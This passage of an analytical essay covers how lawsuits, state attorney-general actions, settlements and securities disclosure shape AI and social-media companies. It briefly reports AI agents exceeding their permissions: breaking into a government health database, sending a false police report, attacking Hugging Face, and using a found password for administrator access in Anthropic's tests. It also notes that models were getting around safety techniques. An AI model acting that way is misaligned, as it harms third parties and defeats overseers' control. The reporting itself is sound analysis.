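| OpenAI agrees to refer more threatening users to police | February 2026 | A mass shooting in Canada had led ministers there to demand it; Joshi had not yet sued |

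There is fairly good evidence that lawsuits influenced the timing. OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had led it to share more immediately. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have introduced the same safeguards without a suit, because it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after users complained and before any of these families sued.

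Meta offers a rough comparison. Reuters had published a critical investigation of its chatbots and the FTC had sent it the same questions, but it faced no private death suit as prominent as Raine. It still announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, which suggests that press and regulatory attention might have been enough to produce them. But the lawsuits could also have influenced Meta, because its managers could see what was happening to their competitors and journalists took much of their material from the complaints.

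A court order is the clearest evidence of causation, and one small example dates from April 2026. A woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her obtained an order that OpenAI keep the man's account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order kept the company from lifting the suspension but did not change how ChatGPT works.

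### The Tesla verdict

A case about driving software has gone much further than the chatbot cases. In 2019, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a crash involving Autopilot. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads for which it was not designed. Tesla blamed only the driver and had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom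 refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

Private investigation in the case also recovered important crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it could not locate. The plaintiffs' expert found the data on the car's own computer, and they used it at trial. But discovery and expert work on this scale are expensive, and lawyers will normally pay for them only if the injuries are severe enough to make a large award likely.

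Any change in the cars is hard to attribute to the verdict. Tesla had already recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, after an investigation by the federal road safety agency. It stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing in February 2026 because the state's motor vehicle department had threatened to suspend its sales licence. The verdict most visibly affected other lawsuits. Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, but it settled several cases in the months after losing this one.

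### Whether liability makes anything safer

Economists have better evidence from medicine than from technology, because American states have limited malpractice damages at different times. Researchers can compare patient outcomes in states that changed their law with outcomes elsewhere over the same years. If the threat of damages makes doctors careful, patients should suffer more avoidable injuries after a state caps damages.

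In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zabinski and Black studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Hospital injuries that good care should prevent, such as infections and objects left inside patients, rose gradually in those states compared with other states. The gradual rise makes sense if hospitals slowly let safety routines lapse, but it also means other causes had more time to affect the results.

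Other studies have found otherwise. Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), found no decline in the quality of care after states capped damages, but signs of improvement where states began to judge doctors by a more demanding standard. Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), examined a more extreme limit on lawsuits by comparing active-duty members of the US armed forces, who cannot sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who can. This immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients.

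The details of a reform can even reverse its effect. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Currie and MacLeod studied American births from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages increased complications in labour. Complications fell under a different reform, which ended the rule that one defendant, typically a rich hospital, might have to pay for everyone's mistakes, and so made doctors liable for more of their own.

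Rubin and Shepherd, in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), linked state limits on lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so more people bought them. Liability could do similar harm in AI if a developer withheld a useful medical chatbot for fear of lawsuits. The exact number of deaths deserves little weight because it is hard to separate the effect of these laws from everything else that changed in a state over two decades.

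The studies give reason to expect some effect from liability, but not a large or automatic one. Doctors' responses to liability are an imperfect guide to how AI developers will respond. Insurance pays most malpractice awards, often without raising the careless doctor's premium by much, so a developer that pays its own damages may respond more strongly. But medicine has licensing and settled standards of care, so doctors know what a court will expect. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that for AI, a clear standard might matter more than a bigger award.

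### Injuries that lawsuits miss

Tort law works best when one company seriously injures one identifiable person. When harm is spread thinly across many people, nobody may have enough at stake to sue, and courts are wary of organisations that try to recover the cost for everyone. A California appeal court recently refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over social media's effect on children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

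In November 2026, four advocacy groups took a different legal approach to the danger of AI agents acting outside human control. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, which lets a judge order a company to change its conduct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which agents broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups don't seek damages, which this law doesn't offer. They must still show that they lost money or property themselves, although California's highest court has accepted an organisation's spending to counter an unlawful practice as a loss.

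Even a badly injured plaintiff can lose if the cause of the injury is unclear. One company may have trained the AI model, another adapted it, and a third connected it to a customer's files. Each can blame the others. Without logs from all of them, the plaintiff may be unable to show whose mistake caused the injury.

Contracts keep some other claims out of court. OpenAI's standard terms for American users require most disputes to go to arbitration, a private process with little discovery and no jury, and bar class actions unless the user opts out within 30 days. The clause is weaker against children, who can usually cancel their contracts, and has little force against people who never agreed to it. The clause most affects adult users with modest losses. Courts do not always enforce such clauses. A federal judge refused to let Microsoft send ChatGPT users' antitrust claims to arbitration, but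 dismissed the antitrust claim anyway (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

The developer's wealth again limits how much victims can recover after a disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes restrict liability for enormous losses because they consider such liability unfair. A lawsuit may also come far too late, since courts might not function normally after the worst disasters that AI researchers discuss.

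### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest injury but could easily have caused a disaster. The award would reflect the size of the disaster the company risked, and the victim would not have to prove malice or recklessness.

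Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million. A developer worth $50 billion can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is $5 million, which leaves $95 million of expected harm that ordinary damages don't cover. Suppose also that the same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident instead. If a court would award $950 million in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer would expect to pay another $95 million. It would then have a reason to spend up to the full $100 million on preventing the flaw.

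The arithmetic depends on numbers that nobody knows. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of a thousand or more, and each side in a lawsuit would hire its own experts. A regulator has to guess too, but it makes one estimate for a whole industry, while juries would make a new one in every case.

Constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident in the example had cost its victim $10 million, the award would be 95 times that. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused, which helps Weil. But it has also said that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the case, and almost all the possible victims of a catastrophe would be outside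 it.

The proposal also relies on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe and becoming public. Some catastrophes might come without warning, particularly if a model behaved well until it was capable of doing great damage. A company that risked a $950 million award for revealing a small accident would also have a strong reason to hide it. Near-miss damages would therefore probably need a legal duty to report incidents, with a serious penalty for failing to do so.

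### Laws that could end the lawsuits

Tort liability survives a deregulatory period only if legislators leave it alone. They can remove it directly with a liability shield, which gives companies immunity from certain suits. In 1996, Section 230 created such a shield for online services that carry their users' posts. Section 230 fits chatbots badly because they generate their own answers, and Stan reports that courts have rejected it as a defence for them.

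Several lawmakers have proposed new laws to protect AI developers from liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers whose systems are used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, provided that the developers publish technical information about those systems. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further. If frontier developers published safety reports, it would have protected them from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. Such a law would remove liability for ordinary carelessness in the largest disasters, where liability is already weakest because a developer can't pay more than it has.

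Other proposals would expand developers' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would declare AI systems to be products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. That would settle whether AI systems are products, which the parties in San Francisco have been disputing.

Federal preemption could also block state tort suits, depending heavily on the statute's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a statute displacing any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not block tort suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute displacing state "requirements" for medical devices did block them, because a jury's verdict also imposes duties on a manufacturer. A bill to preempt state AI rules could therefore block many injury claims without mentioning lawsuits.

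The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 might have spared tort law because it used the words "law or regulation". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump's December 2025 order does not reach judge-made tort law. It created a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. A president cannot cancel a state's law by order, so the order works only as far as judges accept the department's arguments or states give in.

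The three December bills spare stronger state laws, but the White House has asked Congress for broader preemption. The administration's March 2026 recommendations would keep generally applicable state laws against fraud and harm to children, but would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If courts counted damages as a penalty, this restriction would defeat claims like Joshi's but leave the Raines', which involve no third party, largely unaffected.

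## State attorneys general and the social media settlements

The White House's preemption proposals would spare general state laws against fraud and harm to children. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, have used such consumer protection laws successfully against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2026, New Mexico won two jury verdicts against the company, and 51 attorneys general obtained a settlement worth at least $12 billion. Nine states are now suing OpenAI on similar grounds.

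### How a state suit works

Like the FTC, states can act against claims that are likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. Many states also treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The attorney general usually has to prove only the practice, not that it injured a particular customer, and so avoids the problem of proving causation in the private chatbot suits. If a company advertised an app as safe for children while its own tests showed otherwise, the state could win by presenting the advertisement and the test results.

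Attorneys general have not agreed to a company's terms of service, so the arbitration clauses and class action bans in those terms do not bind the state. Most attorneys general can demand documents and testimony before they sue, while private plaintiffs normally have to wait until a judge has let their case go forward.

Courts calculate penalties per violation, so the total can far exceed what anyone lost. Suppose the law allows $5,000 per violation and a company shows a misleading safety label to 200,000 parents. The maximum is $5,000 if the label counts as one violation, but $1 billion if each parent counts as one, even if no parent could prove a loss of $50. Judges often have to decide how to count violations and how much of the maximum to impose.

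Judges can change the penalties in these cases by billions of dollars. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 43,899,720 times by misleading Facebook users about their data and other matters (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). That is about 20 violations for each of the state's 2.1 million residents. At $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed $219 billion. In October, Judge Francis Mathew cut the penalty to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

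Picchi's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers* traces the case to a personality quiz that harvested data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Meta called the suit an attempt to impose a "tax on speech" and said it would win on appeal, according to Schuettler's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta's shares traded 2 per cent higher after the announcement, so investors had either feared worse or doubted that the company would pay the full amount.

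States can also sue together, which lets them share the cost of lawyers and experts and makes it harder for a company to wait for one hostile attorney general to leave office. A court can order a company to change its product, which damages alone do not do. The main drawback for victims is that the penalties go to the state. An attorney general also decides when to settle, and may accept a worse result in order to make a large announcement before an election.

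### Getting past Section 230

Social media is the fullest recent test of these powers on a fast-growing, lightly regulated technology. The 1998 federal law on children's data covers only those under 13, and Congress has never regulated how platforms design products for teenagers. Section 230 also blocked many private suits. If posts about extreme dieting harmed a teenager, the platform could argue that other users had written them.

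Lawyers responded by suing over features that the platforms had built themselves. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of a 17-year-old and a 20-year-old who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed. They said it encouraged young people to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the claim was about the filter and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

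Separating design from content is harder in a feed. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases in Oakland, California, assessed the alleged defects one by one. She allowed private plaintiffs' claims about weak age checks and parental controls. But she held that Section 230 barred their design claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, because such limits would restrict when a platform published its users' posts. Deception claims largely avoid this problem because a company's promises about safety are its own statements.

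### Two verdicts in one week

Both kinds of claim reached juries in March 2026. New Mexico argued in a Santa Fe court that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children. State investigators had posed as children on the platforms and recorded the sexual messages and material they received. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, equal to the $5,000 maximum for each of 75,000 violations.

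In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman sued Meta and YouTube for negligence, saying she had become addicted to their products as a child and that the addiction had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Her case was private, and she had to prove the products had harmed her.

Neither sum was large for Meta, which takes in more than $500 million a day, but both verdicts were alarming as indications of what it might owe in other cases. The New Mexico penalty would come to about $60 billion if applied nationwide at the same rate per resident. Thousands of people and school districts had filed private suits like the one in Los Angeles, and two thousand awards of $6 million would total $12 billion. Appeals could have reduced either figure substantially, but Meta now had evidence that juries would find against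 it on both theories.

### The Oakland trial and Meta's settlement

Dozens of states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. They accused Meta of deceiving the public about risks, using unfair features that induced compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026) reports that they sought roughly $200 billion in penalties. The Associated Press reported a theoretical maximum of $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or even impossible.

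The trials also made public thousands of internal Meta documents, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). In Oakland, former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar testified about internal surveys that measured how often users encountered bullying, self-harm and violence.

Meta settled on 26 August, eight days after the trial began. The agreement covered 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It also ended a separate trial under way in Tennessee, as the Free Speech Center noted, and cancelled those that other states were expecting. Some of the terms depend on Meta's competitors:

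| Term | Guaranteed | If TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's payments, over ten years | about $12 billion | about $17 billion |
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | two hours | one hour |
| Default night-time block for users under 18 | midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

The last column applies only if TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, also each pay about $5.3 billion, according to Calvert. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, which is why some accounts put the total at $18 billion.

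Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists other changes for users under 18. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed without algorithmic personalisation. It must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It is also barred from making misleading statements about its safety features, so any future ones would breach a court order as well as consumer law.

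Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that private plaintiffs could not sue over the absence of time limits and night-time blocks as a design defect. She approved the settlement, which includes both, on the day the parties filed it. A settlement can therefore change parts of a product that a lawsuit might not.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. This is a firmer arrangement than the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have, because Meta cannot end it without a court's permission. But the public may learn less from it. Jeff Allen of the Integrity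 Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so private plaintiffs, whose suits continue, will still have to prove their cases. They can, however, use the documents that the trials made public.

### TikTok's deal with Alabama

TikTok settled with one state, Alabama, about a month later. According to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026), it agreed to pay $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Some of the language is identical to that in Meta's agreement, but Keller considers TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison.

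Alabama nevertheless gets almost as much from TikTok's first payment as the $117.1 million that the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced from Meta. The second payment gives Alabama a reason to persuade other states to settle even if they could get better terms by holding out, so a state considering TikTok's offer should probably give less weight to Alabama's advice.

### Objections to the settlements

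Keller calls Meta's conditional payment a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it. Attorneys general are supposed to decide whom to sue based on the evidence, but the states now stand to gain about $5 billion from Meta if they get TikTok and YouTube to adopt terms that Meta negotiated. Meta (2026) says the protections will be truly effective only if its competitors adopt them. This is partly right, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and a company that acts alone may lose users without making anyone safer. TikTok and Google can also refuse the terms and defend themselves in court. Still, the states could have sought the same terms from both companies without taking a competitor's money to do it.

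The constitutional objection concerns the rights of users as well as companies. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the First Amendment can cover a platform's choices about how to arrange a feed. Critics writing in Lawfare point out that in 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a California law on like counts because the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. They argue that states should not use settlements to obtain what they could not enact. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees this as an achievement because the deal quickly brings in a framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require.

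Companies often give up some of their own rights in settlements, but Meta cannot consent for a 17-year-old who wants to read political news at one in the morning. Keller notes that users had no real opportunity to challenge the terms. Because the settlement rests on Meta's consent, it also sets no precedent that would force the same design on a company willing to litigate.

Age checks affect adults too, because Meta has to estimate everyone's age to apply a rule to teenagers. The settlement gives it a year to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy. If a platform with 200 million adult users mistook 1 per cent of them for teenagers, two million adults would be locked out at night until they proved their age, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan. That would be a real loss of privacy and anonymity. Without any check, however, a child can avoid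 every limit by typing a false date of birth.

Other critics think the terms require too little of Meta. The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, offers a feed without personalisation only as an option, and in some clauses commits Meta only to maintain and improve measures it already has. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and so still profits from holding young people's attention. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) makes a similar complaint about data practices. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which also represents plaintiffs against OpenAI, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too much on parents.

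That last criticism is stronger for the supervision tools than for the time limits, which apply unless a parent acts. The states can also answer that a trial verdict would have led to years of appeals. Meta must make most of the changes within six months, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

New Mexico's experience suggests that a state can win stronger protections by litigating than by joining the settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement did not go as far as the protections his state had already secured in court. Those protections include a ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between Meta's AI chatbots and minors, so a state suit over social media has already restricted the design of an AI product. Florida also stayed out of the settlement and is still litigating.

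### What changed, and how late

Meta made some changes before any verdict. In September 2024, eleven months after the states sued, it introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, with private profiles by default and muted notifications overnight. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the Senate had passed a child safety bill two months earlier, so the lawsuit's effect is hard to isolate. The changes due under the settlement are much easier to attribute because a court has ordered Meta to make them. As of early December 2026, though, most of the deadlines were still ahead. The main product changes were due by late February 2027 and the age checks by August 2027.

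In 2021, former Meta employee Frances Haugen disclosed documents showing that the company's researchers had found by 2019 that Instagram worsened body image for some teenage girls. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers on average, but the finding was a specific warning. The main product changes will arrive more than seven years after it, and a girl who was 13 in 2019 turned 20 in the year of the settlement, too old for any of its protections.

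Delay also makes a penalty weaker as a deterrent. A company that expects to pay later can invest the money in the meantime, so a future payment counts for less today:

weight today = 1 ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years of delay

At a return of 8 per cent a year, a payment due in 15 years is worth 1 ÷ 1.08^15, or about 0.315, of its face value today. A penalty of $1 billion in 15 years, even if it were certain, would therefore deter a company about as much as a penalty of $315 million today. If a feature would earn the company $400 million now, the company would launch it and still profit after the penalty. If the penalty came after three years, roughly the time between the states' suit and Meta's settlement, it would be equivalent to about $794 million today, and the company would drop the feature.

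The chance of never paying a penalty reduces its expected cost further. If the company in the example had an even chance of never paying, the penalty 15 years away would have an expected present value of less than $160 million. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* recalled that the tobacco companies' settlement of the 1990s took four decades of litigation. At the same rate of return, a dollar of penalty due in 40 years has a present value of less than five cents.

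Paying in instalments also lowers the real cost of a settlement. If Meta paid its guaranteed $12 billion in ten equal yearly payments, starting a year after it signed, they would be worth about $8 billion on the day of signing.

Interest can reverse the incentive to delay once a court has ruled. According to Hendricks, New Mexico's $25 billion judgment grows by 15 per cent a year until Meta pays it. Waiting a year would raise the bill to $28.75 billion. If Meta could earn 8 per cent on its money, that would be equivalent to paying $26.6 billion today, so Meta loses by waiting unless it expects the appeal to succeed. Per-violation penalties can also offset the benefit of delay before a ruling, because violations accumulate while the practice continues. But time limits on lawsuits may exclude the oldest violations, and the managers who approved a feature may have left long before the company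 pays for it.

### Nine states against OpenAI

States have sued over chatbots much sooner than they did over social media. Dozens of them sued Meta 13 years after Instagram's launch, while Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text. Eight of the nine attorneys general are Republicans, which suggests that a Republican administration's preference for light regulation does not bind its own party in the states.

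The main claim in the October suits is deception. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy, particularly to parents, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering violence or suicide. The states also accuse OpenAI of designing models that flatter users and imitate human emotion to make people dependent on them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

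The deception claims fit the general consumer protection laws that states used against Meta. Montana's suit also relies on state privacy law. Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, citing the company's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face. If a court accepts that count, the state will be able to police dangerous tests under a law that does not mention AI.

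The consumer protection claim is also one of the more vulnerable. Consumer protection laws generally cover conduct in trade or commerce, and OpenAI could argue that an internal test that damages another company is neither a sale nor an advertisement. The states would have a stronger case if OpenAI had told customers that its agents were under control when it knew they were not.

The alleged promises vary in strength. OpenAI gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, which a court can compare with what the app told children. A general claim to be "trustworthy" is easier to defend as sales talk, especially because ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. The states also cite OpenAI's original nonprofit structure and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, but they may struggle to show that either affected a parent's decision to let a child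 use ChatGPT.

Claims based on ChatGPT's behaviour rather than OpenAI's statements about it will probably face a free speech defence, but Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to them than it was in the social media cases.

Nine state courts could also rule differently. That makes it likely that at least one case will get past OpenAI's early objections and into discovery, but it also raises everyone's legal costs and could produce conflicting orders about the same product. A joint settlement would avoid these problems, but if it took as long as Meta's did, it would come in 2029. By then, OpenAI will almost certainly have replaced every model named in the complaints.

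## Securities disclosure and shareholder lawsuits

Injured users and state attorneys general mostly sue after a product has hurt someone. Securities law requires disclosure earlier, because a company must describe its business and risks in writing before selling shares to the American public. Google and Meta have made these disclosures for years, but the specialist American AI developers were all private until 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November with a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

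### What companies must tell investors

The main document is the registration statement, or Form S-1, which contains the prospectus that investors read. SEC staff review it and can ask for changes, but the SEC does not vouch for its accuracy. A company may submit drafts confidentially, as Anthropic (2026) did on 1 June, but it must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The public first saw Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, nearly five months after the SEC received the draft.

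After listing, a company files audited annual reports, shorter quarterly reports and prompt reports of certain major events. These events include material cybersecurity incidents, but the rule concerns the company's own systems and data. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the developer might not have to report the break-in under that rule.

Private companies file none of these reports, but it is still illegal for them to lie when they sell shares. Albert Saniger, whom the SEC charged over orders that contract workers were really entering, founded and ran a private company, the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $42 million from investors, and the Justice Department also charged him criminally.

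### From a false statement to damages

Shareholders sue mainly under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court listed what they have to prove:

- a material misstatement, or an omission that makes another statement misleading
- intent to deceive, which most courts take to include serious recklessness
- a connection with the purchase or sale of shares
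- reliance on the misstatement
- a financial loss
- a causal link between the misstatement and the loss

Courts usually presume that investors relied on a false statement if the shares trade on a busy exchange, because the statement affects the market price even for investors who never read it. Investors in a private company do not get this presumption, which makes a class action much harder.

Companies that stay silent are also usually safe from these lawsuits. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not breach Rule 10b-5 merely by leaving something out. A developer that publishes nothing about an alarming test result therefore runs less legal risk than one that publishes a reassuring summary of it.

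The law is stricter about registration statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material error or the omission of a required fact, even if the mistake was honest. But investors cannot recover any loss above the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. Someone who bought at the opening price and later sold at $90 could recover nothing under Section 11, even if the prospectus had been false.

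Under Rule 10b-5, the basic calculation is:

damages = inflation per share × shares bought at the inflated price and still held when the truth came out

Suppose a listed developer announces that its agents have never left their test environment, although its managers know that one has destroyed a hospital's records, costing the hospital $200 million. When the truth comes out, the shares fall from $100 to $80. A general fall in the market explains $5 of that, so the lie inflated the price by $15. If investors bought 40 million shares at $100 after the announcement and still held them when the truth came out, their damages are $600 million. A 1995 law limits each investor's damages to the purchase price minus the average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the shares average $92 over that period, the limit is $8 a share, or $320 million in all.

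This sum excludes the hospital's $200 million and any harm to its patients. If the share price had not moved, the shareholders could have claimed nothing, however badly patients were hurt. The company or its insurer usually pays, so current shareholders bear most of the cost and the managers who lied bear very little. A pension fund that bought some of its shares before the lie and some after would pay part of its own compensation.

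### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's warnings to investors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The most quoted warning was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Anthropic's chief executive had often said before.

Some of the detail was more useful. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It added that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques and that it might become less able to measure their alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills also reports that four models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. One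 used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

The most important new information was about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a threshold for this, which it meets if it observes or expects twice the normal pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing and found that the wording changed within about two weeks:

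| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said about acceleration |
|---|---|
| August, public risk report | Leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two |
| 26 October, first public filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November, first amendment | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
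| 10 November, second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone could read the filing for free, so investors had no private information, but people who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed the news.

Legal liability may explain part of the change. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook on this theory over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook's data. Such rulings encourage corrections like admitting past failures to notice acceleration. But Anthropic was also updating its figures at the time, and METR, an outside evaluator, was about to publish. On 5 November, METR's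 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

METR had also seen more than investors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Investors later learned that Anthropic had met the threshold, but not which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Securities law requires companies to warn of material risks but usually lets them keep the underlying research secret.

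The warnings did not deter buyers. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78. The company sold the shares above that range, and they opened 34 per cent above the sale price, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Investors were probably paying partly for faster research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if that fails. Disclosing a danger to the public can raise the share price when the danger is also a source of profit.

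Investors who objected would have little power. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the directors. This arrangement also protects the company from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for describing AI's risks to its shareholders while omitting most of the risks to everyone else. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to other people. Securities law already covers such harm when the company expects to pay for it through lawsuits or lost customers. Disclosure therefore depends partly on tort law. If Congress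 shielded developers from lawsuits, they would have less reason to tell investors about these harms.

Lawsuits can also make companies more guarded. Anthropic warned in its filing that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". Mowshowitz complains that the filing treats existential risk briefly and in the passive voice.

A company's filing can also reveal other companies' deals. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that a competitor's registration statement revealed Anthropic's largest known contract before Anthropic had published any filing of its own. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax had also already published prospectuses for their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong. As more developers list, it becomes harder for any of them to keep such deals private.

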